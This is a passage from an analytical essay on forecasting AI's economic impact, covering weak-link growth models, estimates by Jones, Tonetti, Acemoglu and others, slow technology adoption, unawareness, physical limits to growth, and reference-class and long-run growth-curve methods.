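### Why the size of the effect is so hard to bound

The table applies the formula to larger shares of the economy and to other values of σ.

| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
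|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | up 0.9% | up 2% | up 8% |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

The gains are small across the top row and differ enormously at the bottom. Someone using the same formula correctly could conclude that AI will never matter much if they look at what it has automated so far, or that the gains have no limit if they imagine it automating everything.

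The last few tasks to be automated have the largest effect on output. At σ = 0.5, automating 98 per cent of the economy raises output fiftyfold, and automating 99.9 per cent raises it a thousandfold. Two forecasters who differ by less than two percentage points on how much work machines will eventually do can therefore differ twentyfold on the effect, and nobody can forecast the share of work that will remain human in 2080 to within two points.

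Estimates of σ are hardly better. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Taylor reports on the Conversable Economist that in Jones's journal article, replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19 per cent, which implies a σ of 0.2. In his slides, Jones says that unlimited software would add 2 per cent, which implies 0.5. Values well below 1 fit the history of computers, so the right-hand column of the table is probably too optimistic. But all the evidence comes from an economy in which people did much of the work, and σ could differ in one where they did almost none.

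The formula also gives the share of the economy that AI would have to make unlimited to match the industrial revolution. In Muehlhauser's series, income per person rises more than thirtyfold in two centuries. To raise output thirtyfold, AI would have to make 99.96 per cent of the economy unlimited if σ = 0.3, about 97 per cent if σ = 0.5, and only 57 per cent if σ = 0.8.

These figures make AI's task look harder than it is because they hold everything else fixed. When a machine does half of an office's work, the staff can spend their time on the other half. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones (2025) allows for this by assuming that a laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money to the tasks machines can't do. His equations imply that, at σ = 0.5, unlimited free machines for half of all research tasks would make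 progress four times as fast as with people alone, rather than twice as fast. With machines for nine tenths of the tasks, progress would be a hundred times as fast, rather than ten times.

If freed workers and equipment could all move in the same way across the whole economy, and were just as productive in their new tasks, a thirtyfold rise would require automating about 82 per cent of the economy at σ = 0.5, or 91 per cent at σ = 0.3. Not all programmers can become electricians, so the answer probably lies between these figures and the higher ones.

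Benjamin Jones also finds that a small improvement in research machines speeds up progress only in proportion to their share of research spending. If machines account for a fifth of the budget, making them 10 per cent better speeds up research by about 2 per cent. As they keep improving, their share of the budget falls and each further improvement speeds up research less, unless they can also do new tasks. An AI system that can do one more kind of work may therefore raise growth more than one that is ten times better at work it already does.

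Weak links limit gains but not losses. At σ = 0.5, unlimited software would add 2 per cent to output, but losing nine tenths of the software people now use would reduce output by about 15 per cent. Jones concludes that weak links may speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits. AI could then become historically important through the damage it does, long before it adds much to growth.

### Two simulations of the future

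Jones and Tonetti also tried to work out what past automation implies about the future, so they first estimated how much of the economy's work machines had already taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that an industry has needed for decades, such as tilling soil or painting cars, and to estimate when machines took over each one. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in private business in 1950, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

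They conclude that machines improve at a typical task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Most of the benefit comes from giving machines more tasks rather than improving them at tasks they already do. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with the same improvements to existing machines.

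Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave a minimum of 5 points across industries, whereas the March draft gives 3. Automation has clearly mattered for growth, but the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on.

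Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises very slowly, to about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. In Jones's slides, the figure for 2060 was 19 per cent in February and 15 per cent in May.

The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Jones calls this "Moore's Law everywhere", after the trend of chips holding ever more transistors. In the May version, growth reaches 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040. Income in 2040 is about 3.2 times what it would be on the old trend, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation has growth starting at 4.7 per cent in 2020, much faster than the American economy has grown since, so it is better treated as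 an extreme case than a forecast. Jones and Tonetti expect something between the two simulations.

Even the slow simulation offers limited reassurance, because its long-run result depends heavily on Φ, the strength of the loop. Φ is 0.95 in the simulation, and growth would explode at 1 or above. With the population growing at 1 per cent a year, the economy would eventually grow at 19 per cent a year, though it would take a very long time to reach that rate. If Φ were 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's estimates are nowhere near precise enough to tell whether Φ is 0.90, 0.95, or at least 1.

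They also tried three assumptions about how automation ends: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If machines do everything, growth explodes, but if people keep 3 per cent of tasks, it eventually falls to about half a per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Yet if AI continues the historical pattern, the three paths look the same for 75 years, so someone in 2090 with a century and a half of excellent data could still be unable to tell whether growth was about to explode or fade.

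### The low end

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks and cut the cost of doing them by about 14 per cent. Multiplying these gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

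This method is reasonable for small changes, but it is hard to get a large estimate from it without assuming that AI will do much more. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year for the same period, about ten times his figure.

These numbers can be compared with Crafts's estimates for older technologies, though he measured something slightly different. By Acemoglu's estimate, AI would matter much less over ten years than steam did in its best two decades, when steam added 0.38 percentage points a year. By Aghion and Bunel's, AI would be about as important as computers were before 1990. Neither estimate would make AI the most important technology ever, at least not yet.

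When Acemoglu was writing, GPT-4 was among the best models. METR later put its time horizon on software tasks at a few minutes of human work, whereas models now manage tasks that take people many hours. His assumption about how many tasks AI could profitably do therefore looks too low, although the economy-wide data haven't refuted his conclusion. He also set aside AI's possible effects on scientific discovery, which he didn't expect to matter much within ten years. That was defensible for a ten-year estimate made in 2024, but it means his figure can't be used as a limit on what AI will eventually do.

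### Do these models assume that automation comes slowly?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that the links will last. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest simulation, and attributes nearly all of the difference to how soon robots will be able to do general physical work. The blogger expects such robots around 2030 and reads Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation as putting them in the 2040s or later. On this view, once people are no longer the weak link, σ stops mattering in the way Jones and Tonetti suppose, and growth is limited by something more like energy shortages.

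Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, so they could hardly show the effects of recent AI. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. The main support for this very bold prediction is the trend in METR's time horizons, which are based on work done on computers. Driving is only one physical task, and one of the best-funded to automate, but as Jones notes, self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after they finished a desert race in 2005.

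Coey (2026) makes a better criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, one that doesn't depend on when robots arrive. Coey points out that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a set pattern, so inventors can't target the tasks holding the economy back. Real inventors would have good reason to target them because, as Jones himself says, weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. If electricians were the last obstacle to a tenfold rise in output, companies would spend enormous sums on machines that could wire a house.

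The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself, and it has no digital workers that a company could copy. Adding any of these would probably speed up growth in the model, though Coey admits that suggesting additions is much easier than building a model that includes them. Money doesn't always remove a weak link. For example, governments and drug companies have spent heavily on Alzheimer's disease for decades without finding a cure.

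Davidson and colleagues addressed the same dispute when they wrote that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. Both sides accept that a feedback loop speeds growth up and weak links slow it down, so they mainly disagree about how many tasks will pass from people to machines each year. In past data, about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks were automated each year. The cautious simulation is about right for the next few decades if AI raises that rate only slightly, but not if AI raises it tenfold.

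### From invention to use

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a worker. Real firms often take much longer, which adds a further delay that the disagreements above don't cover. Electric motors are the classic example.

Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery at the turn of the century, and that they took about two more decades to reach half. In older factories, one large steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits. The large gains came when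 engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines could then stand wherever the work required, in lighter, single-storey buildings. But this usually meant building a new factory, so owners whose old one was still sound had good reason to wait.

Most offices already have computers and an internet connection, so they can adopt AI without new wiring. But firms may still have to reorganise their work around it, and a company that uses AI to write its usual reports faster is like the factory that kept its shafts. AI might help firms with that reorganisation, which a motor could not do for a factory.

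The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build a general argument on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Progress in methods can be very fast while the rest takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and users or regulators want evidence of safety first. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Their view is compatible with AI reaching Level 8 on Silver's scale, but hard to reconcile with Level 10 by 2040.

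Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and power stations. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use their own systems in research without waiting for others to adopt them, and for new firms that have no old habits to change. If machines can eventually do nearly everything, slow adoption would delay the thirtyfold rise but not make it smaller. A task that always needs people, however, would permanently limit the size of the rise.

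Data from 2026 show AI spreading quickly by historical standards, though its effects on results are harder to find. The share of American firms reporting AI use in a Census Bureau survey rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use it in a little under five years. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for electric motors, because a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

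McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. This suggests that using more AI hasn't yet been enough to increase the share of firms that profit from it. Gains may still be growing at the firms that already had some, and companies that are still paying to set up a new system may not profit from it for a while.

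A large effect should appear first in software, because AI is so good at programming. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. This is roughly what the weak-link formula would predict. At σ = 0.5, making programming 2.8 times as productive would raise releases by 30 per cent if programming accounted for about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release. On the same assumptions, even unlimited programming would raise releases by only about 56 per cent until AI also took over the testing, design and decisions that make up the rest of the work.

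Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found no corresponding rise in downloads. Some of the new software may be bad, or too recent for users to have found it. But people also have limited time to try new programs, and making programs easier to write doesn't give them more time.

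## What it means for an impact to exceed comprehension

Economists' growth models disagree enormously about AI, but they do at least give numbers. Other writers say that AI's impact will be beyond comprehension. The essay *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* makes a strong case for AI at Level 10 on Silver's scale within 50 years. It describes possible wonders "beyond our imagining" and finds it "difficult to place a limit on the possibilities". Its author reports going "mindblind" after staring at this future for too long. These phrases sound like one idea, but they run together at least four claims:

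- Nobody can imagine what the future will contain.
- Nobody can predict the course it will take.
- Nobody knows an upper limit to the size of the change.
- People can state the size of the change but can't feel it.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. People can easily imagine the weather on a given day next year, even though nobody can predict it. Only the last two claims are about size, and a change can be both unimaginable and small. Hardly anyone in 1900 could have imagined speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible, but it has had little effect on the world.

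### Possibilities that nobody has in mind

Someone who has never thought of a possibility can't assign it a probability, even a low one. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), count people as aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in a decision without more evidence or reflection. Forgetting something obvious therefore counts as unawareness, as does lacking the concept. Early industrialists lacked the concept of a greenhouse effect, so they couldn't have worried about warming the planet.

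Unawareness doesn't always lead to bad decisions. When Icelanders built their first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Climate change played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson think hydropower was arguably the right choice, even though the people who made it didn't know one of the best reasons for it.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for changing probabilities when a new possibility comes to mind. The rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. Suppose a doctor gives flu a 60 per cent chance and malaria 40 per cent, then learns of a third disease and gives it 20 per cent. Flu falls to 48 per cent and malaria to 32, still a ratio of three to two.

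This rule seems too conservative for long-range forecasts. Someone in 1750 might have thought world population was three times as likely to stay below two billion as to exceed it. If they had then thought of fertiliser made from air, they would have had good reason to change that ratio, because such fertiliser makes only the larger population more likely. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality.

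In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson argues that ordinary probability theory can handle all this, because becoming aware of something means becoming able to draw finer distinctions. On this view, the forecaster in 1750 could already consider the outcome "more than two billion people", but couldn't yet divide it into futures with and without synthetic fertiliser. If she is right, one can give a broad outcome a probability without imagining the details, though it may be a bad probability.

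People can also name some things without knowing what they would be like. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that rational choice principles offer no guidance on many of life's biggest decisions, such as whether to have a child, because the experience would change the person deciding. Steele and Stefánsson interpret these as decisions in which people expect to become aware of new possibilities. People can't predict what those possibilities will be, but they can learn to recognise situations that are likely to reveal them. A radically new technology is such a situation, so it makes sense to expect surprises from AI, but not necessarily large ones.

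### Minds that outsiders can't predict

The idea that forecasting will fail at a particular point comes mainly from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He drew on Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine, but thought Good had ignored its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. He wrote that science fiction writers had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now felt that "an opaque wall across the future" was close.

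Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to explain why a weaker player can't predict all of a stronger player's moves. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Predicting inventions is hard for a similar reason, even when no superhuman minds are involved, since someone who could describe a future invention in full working detail would already have invented it.

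But a stronger mind is still predictable in some ways. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on an email list, where people often compared humans facing superhuman minds to insects facing humans. Hal Finney replied that insects do predict people in the few ways that matter to insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who want to catch them, and fleas and cockroaches have long thrived around humans without understanding anything about human society.

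Vinge's summary in the debate was milder than his essay, saying only that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to be claiming little more than that big changes would come once superhuman minds existed. Hanson had wanted him to defend his views on how soon and how fast, but Vinge didn't treat those views as part of the idea. Hanson's complaint seems fair, because saying that the future will be hard to understand doesn't give an estimate of anything. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, imagined a future in which human beings dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities that no novelist could write about, but an economist recorded only a modest rise in national income.

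### Numbers that people can't feel

Scope insensitivity means that people's feelings about a problem, and the amount they would pay to solve it, tend to barely change as the problem gets larger. In the best-known experiment, from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in ponds of waste oil and asked how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered $80, $78 and $88 on average, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the offer by only 10%.

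Critics of the experiment point out that participants also heard that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, which may have made all three numbers seem small. The economist Richard Carson has pointed to many other surveys in which people did offer more money to protect more. The effect is probably strongest when people see a single number and have nothing to compare it with, which is how most people hear forecasts about AI.

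A forecast that AI will multiply world output by ten may feel much the same as a forecast that it will multiply output by a hundred. Silver's scale could make this worse, because a tenfold difference adds only one level. If we take the scale literally, most of the expected impact in the LEAP survey comes from Level 10, so forecasters who don't feel much difference between Levels 9 and 10 could badly misjudge the average.

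People can do arithmetic with numbers they can't intuitively grasp. They can work out that 200,000 birds are a hundred times as many as 2,000 without picturing them. Awe is not good evidence of size, since someone overwhelmed by the thought of a trillion robots would probably also be overwhelmed by a billion.

### Forecasting the year 2000 from 1750

Someone in 1750 trying to foresee the year 2000 could have imagined flying machines, as people had for centuries, but not computers, antibiotics or a bomb that could destroy a city. Predicting the course of events would have been even harder. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that people long regarded the steam engine only as a pump for flooded mines. They could hardly have expected it to lead to railways, and then to electric power.

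The size of the change would have surprised people for a different reason. Going by Muehlhauser's figures for earlier centuries, a careful forecaster in 1750 might have expected income per person to double at most, but it rose more than thirtyfold. The forecaster could have understood an increase that large. Growth of 1.5 per cent a year for 250 years multiplies income by about 41, and any banker at the time could have done that calculation. But the forecaster had no good reason to expect income to grow that fast.

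Even an accurate forecast of income growth would have left a lot out. A labourer told to expect thirty times his income might have pictured the life of a wealthy merchant, but wealthy merchants had no antibiotics. Nathan Rothschild, then possibly the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that cheap antibiotics would now probably cure.

Benjamin Franklin did better than this imaginary forecaster. In 1780 he wrote to the chemist Joseph Priestley that it was impossible to imagine how much power people might have over matter in a thousand years. He suggested that farms might double their output with less labour, and that medicine might prevent or cure every disease, even old age. Franklin foresaw the direction of change without knowing how it would happen. British wheat yields have already risen several times over, so he was too cautious about farming. He has so far been too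 optimistic about medicine, because people still die of old age.

People who already had a working invention often did no better. According to Rosenberg, patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered in communications. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, which used laser light, carried 40,000 in 1988, and cables in the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million. The lawyers' mistake was partly understandable, because lasers were no use for telephone calls until engineers developed much better optical fibres.

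Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use radio for private messages where wires couldn't reach, such as between ships and the shore. But David Sarnoff, who had little formal education and later led the radio company RCA, realised that it could bring news and music into every home. So it was possible to imagine the main use of radio, even though Marconi didn't.

Others understood roughly what an invention was for but misjudged how much it would improve. Before 1950, most people who considered the matter thought a few computers would satisfy world demand. This was reasonable for machines like the ENIAC, which filled a huge room and depended on 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences rejected gas turbines for aircraft because it estimated they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed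 0.4 pounds per horsepower, so the committee's estimate was too high by a factor of almost forty.

Rosenberg argues that "ignorance" is a better word than "uncertainty" for what people knew about the eventual uses of the laser and the computer, because they had no useful probabilities. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that he chose important inventions. That choice makes underestimates look more common than they are, because it leaves out inventions that people wrongly expected to be important. In a published comment on the paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that people half a century earlier had expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. These cases show that people are bad at judging new technologies, but not that they usually expect too little.

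### How could anyone know that the impact will be large?

If an impact is beyond comprehension, it seems that nobody can know it will be large. This objection defeats the argument that AI's effects will be enormous *because* nobody can imagine them. Not knowing an effect's upper limit isn't evidence that it will be large either. Nobody knows the upper limit of the benefits of a drug that has just entered trials, but most such drugs fail.

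However, people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. In a story that Rosenberg repeats, a sceptical member of parliament asked Michael Faraday what his discovery about electricity was good for. Faraday replied that he didn't know, but was certain that the government would one day tax it. The story may not be true, but the reasoning is sensible, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008).

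Yudkowsky considers a game between Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, and a weaker grandmaster. A poor player can't predict either man's next move and would make the same guess for both. The belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it leads to the prediction that the game will end in one of the many positions in which he has won. Any other ending would make that prediction wrong. Similarly, a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend may not know which turns the friend will take, but can still predict that they will arrive.

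A commenter on a repost of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that unpredictable steps can lead to a predictable result without intelligence. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but about half of a large number will come up heads. But the prediction about coins works because chance variations average out, while the one about Kasparov depends on knowing that he wants to win and is good at chess.

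In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. The Future of Life Institute recounts that professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory, whereas AlphaGo chose its moves only to maximize its chance of winning. Someone who didn't understand those moves could still have predicted the result, but only by knowing that AlphaGo was the stronger player. Lee himself had predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Knowing which side is stronger usually requires a record of past results.

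The argument is weaker for whole societies, which don't have a single goal. Someone in 1750 who learned that people would know far more science could reasonably have predicted that fewer children would die, because nearly all parents want their children to live. But it wouldn't have helped them predict that people would choose to have smaller families, or that governments would build nuclear weapons. The inference works best for goals that most people share and continue to pursue. If AI systems acted on goals of their own, forecasters would need to know those goals too.

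It also requires a problem on which greater ability makes a difference. Kasparov could beat almost anyone at chess, but he couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Designing better drugs may be more like chess, since even the best chemists leave a lot of room for improvement, but greater ability would do little to shorten the wait for results from a seven-year trial.

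The chess example therefore gives some support to the claim that if AI becomes much better than people at invention, and people can direct it, many things that people have long wanted and that better inventions could provide will probably improve a great deal. But we can't infer from it exactly how much they will improve, or whether AI will matter more than electricity.

### Hard to bound doesn't mean unbounded

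The idea that AI's impact has no known upper limit comes partly from growth models in which output becomes infinite, and partly from the size of the universe. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building more robots. Their number doubles every year at first, then every six months, reaching ten trillion by 2075. That would leave about 94,000 tonnes of asteroid for each robot. If each robot and its share of the factories weighed 100 tonnes, they would use up all of Ceres after about ten more doublings, which would take another five years.

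In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. If output grew by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its current size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people couldn't leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. So each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

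Faster growth reaches the same point much sooner:

years = ln(total increase) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 30 per cent a year, the answer is about 620 years. The result hardly depends on the number of atoms. People could reach only a few million of the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars in 620 years, but counting only the atoms around those stars would bring the limit forward by just 40 years or so.

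Output measures value, though, and a better song doesn't need more atoms than a worse one. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds to readers who think creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material. He had already accepted that one could imagine technology supporting several economies the size of today's world economy per atom, but he wouldn't bet on it. His argument makes 8,200 more years of 2 per cent growth seem very unlikely but doesn't prove it impossible.

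Energy sets a much nearer limit on Earth. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use kept growing at its historical pace, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source. At 2.3 per cent growth a year, energy use would by then be roughly ten thousand times what it is now. The table shows how soon an economy would reach each limit at different growth rates. The last column assumes that energy use grows as fast as output.

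| Yearly growth | Output 3 × 10^70 times as large | Energy use 10,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,200 years | 465 years |
| 30% | 620 years | 35 years |
| 100% | 234 years | 13 years |

The limit set by the galaxy's atoms barely constrains forecasts for this century. By 2100, output would be about four times as large if it grew 2 per cent a year, and about 270 million times as large if it grew 30 per cent a year. Both multiples are tiny compared with 10^70, so the limit rules out only forecasts of infinite output.

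The heat limit could matter within decades if growth were explosive. Growth of 30 per cent a year couldn't continue until 2100 unless much economic activity moved off the Earth or each unit of output needed far less energy. A tenfold improvement in energy efficiency would postpone the limit by only about nine years. But even if output could only grow ten thousandfold, that would be hundreds of times the increase that followed the industrial revolution. The limit therefore leaves plenty of room for AI to surpass every earlier technology, though it doesn't make that more likely.

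We also can't infer much from physical limits about when growth will slow. In *The outer limits* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy argues that the present trajectory can't continue much longer. Karnofsky calculates that 2 per cent growth could last for up to another 82 centuries. He concludes that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries ever, and that people should take seriously the possibility that growth will stop, explode or collapse. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that growth will stay at 2 per cent forever, but a weak reason to expect a break soon. Growth could continue for the rest of this century and then fade over several thousand years.

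Karnofsky's case for expecting something sooner is that growth has sped up over thousands of years. He cites David Roodman, who fitted a curve to the historical record and found that it implied infinite output this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits. But in a comment on *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a reader pointed out that world output since 1950 looks like ordinary exponential growth, without further acceleration. The same reader distinguished output that eventually passes any limit from output that does so by 2050, though output probably can't do either if Karnofsky is right about the atoms.

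## How forecasters estimate effects without precedent

A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain can check how often it rained on similar days. Nobody can do this for AI, because no earlier technology could do most of people's thinking for them. Forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence, such as other inventions, the history of economic growth, expert opinion or government bond prices. Their answers differ enormously, often because of a choice they made before looking at any evidence about AI.

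### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. The forecaster picks a class that AI belongs to, counts how many of its members had the effect being forecast, and adjusts for whatever is special about AI.

To estimate the chance that AI will match the industrial revolution, a forecaster can start with how many general-purpose technologies have had effects on that scale. In 2005 the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 such technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, Garfinkel singles out two as revolutionary, domesticated crops and the steam engine. Two out of 24 gives AI a starting chance of about 8 per cent of being as revolutionary.

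If AI belongs with crops and steam instead, the chance is 100 per cent, but only because that class contains no failures. Garfinkel suggests counting AI as having revolutionised society once automation is nearly complete, so anyone who puts AI in this class has already assumed most of the answer. The same two cases can also be used to estimate how often such revolutions happen. Two in about 12,000 years is one every 6,000, which puts the chance of another by 2100 at just over 1 per cent.

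A sceptic might class AI with inventions that people oversold, such as the airship, but the success rate is then zero only because the sceptic chose a class of failures. Earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI also ended in disappointment and seem a better comparison, but the 1980s boom is a poor match because it involved far less money. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the most ambitious single project of that boom received about $500 million over a decade. Large technology companies now spend more than a hundred times that on AI infrastructure every year, though this doesn't show that they are right about AI.

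A fairer reference class would include every invention that once looked as promising as AI does now, whether or not it succeeded. Nobody has a good list of those, so reference classes are more useful for showing how much a forecast depends on the choice of comparison than for settling on a number.

### Extending the history of growth

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the past into eras and compares how fast world output grew in each. By his rough estimates, output doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under modern industry. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up another 60-fold. If a new era sped it up by a similar factor, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

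Hanson also used the pattern to guess when this might happen. Hunting and farming each multiplied output by a few hundred before a faster era began. Industry has multiplied it more than a hundredfold since 1820, so a new era could begin this century. Hanson thought the pattern only weakly suggested this. The pattern consists of only two transitions, and the output figures for early humans are little more than guesses about population. Nothing in the pattern indicates that AI would cause the next era, though Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that could replace human workers.

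David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) replaced the separate eras with one smooth curve, plus random shocks, fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE. Without the shocks, the curve is roughly:

growth rate of output is proportional to output^0.55

In Roodman's model, each doubling of output makes growth about 1.46 times as fast, so output becomes infinite on a definite date. His median estimate of that date was 2047. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and might either explode or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output.

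The main objection is that growth has slowed since the 1960s, but on the curve it should have sped up. Ignoring random shocks, an economy on course to reach infinity 28 years after 2019 should have been growing at 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or 6.5 per cent a year, in 2019. Actual growth was below 3 per cent. Starting from 3 per cent with the same exponent of 0.55, the economy would take about 60 years to reach infinity, which moves the date to around 2080.

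The slowdown probably has a lot to do with falling birth rates. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. Since the 1960s people have chosen to have smaller families as they got richer, and world population growth has fallen from about 2 per cent a year to under 1. AI that did research could take the place of the missing people and restart the loop. But this forecast relies on a theory about AI, and the curve contains no evidence about whether that theory is true.

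### Is this century likely to be special?

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argued in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) that claims about the unique importance of our own time should start from a very low probability. He defined the most influential time as the one when people can do the most good by using their resources directly instead of saving them for later. He suggested that people who knew nothing about their place in history should think of themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity lasts a million years, with equal numbers of people in each of the 10,000 centuries, the chance that this century is the most influential is 1 in 10,000.

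Evidence can raise that figure, according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

If the prior probability that this century is the most influential is about 1 in 10,000, evidence that is 100 times more likely in the most influential century than in an ordinary one raises it to 1 per cent. A factor of 1,000 raises it to 9 per cent, and a factor of 10,000 to 50 per cent. MacAskill doubted that the arguments about AI were that strong. He also expected later generations to know more and so to use their resources better.

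Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, replied that the starting probability should favour early centuries because some decisive events, such as humanity destroying itself, can happen only once. One simple way to allow for this is Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of an event in the next century at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* centuries without one. The result depends heavily on where the count starts. Counting the 100 centuries since farming began gives about 1 per cent, a hundred times MacAskill's figure, while counting all 3,000 or so centuries of our species gives about 0.03 per cent.

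A forecaster could also give more weight to periods of fast change, since people can't influence much in a century when nothing is changing. Karnofsky calculates that 2 per cent growth could last for about 82 centuries. If each of them is equally likely to be the most influential, the starting chance for this one is a little over 1 per cent.

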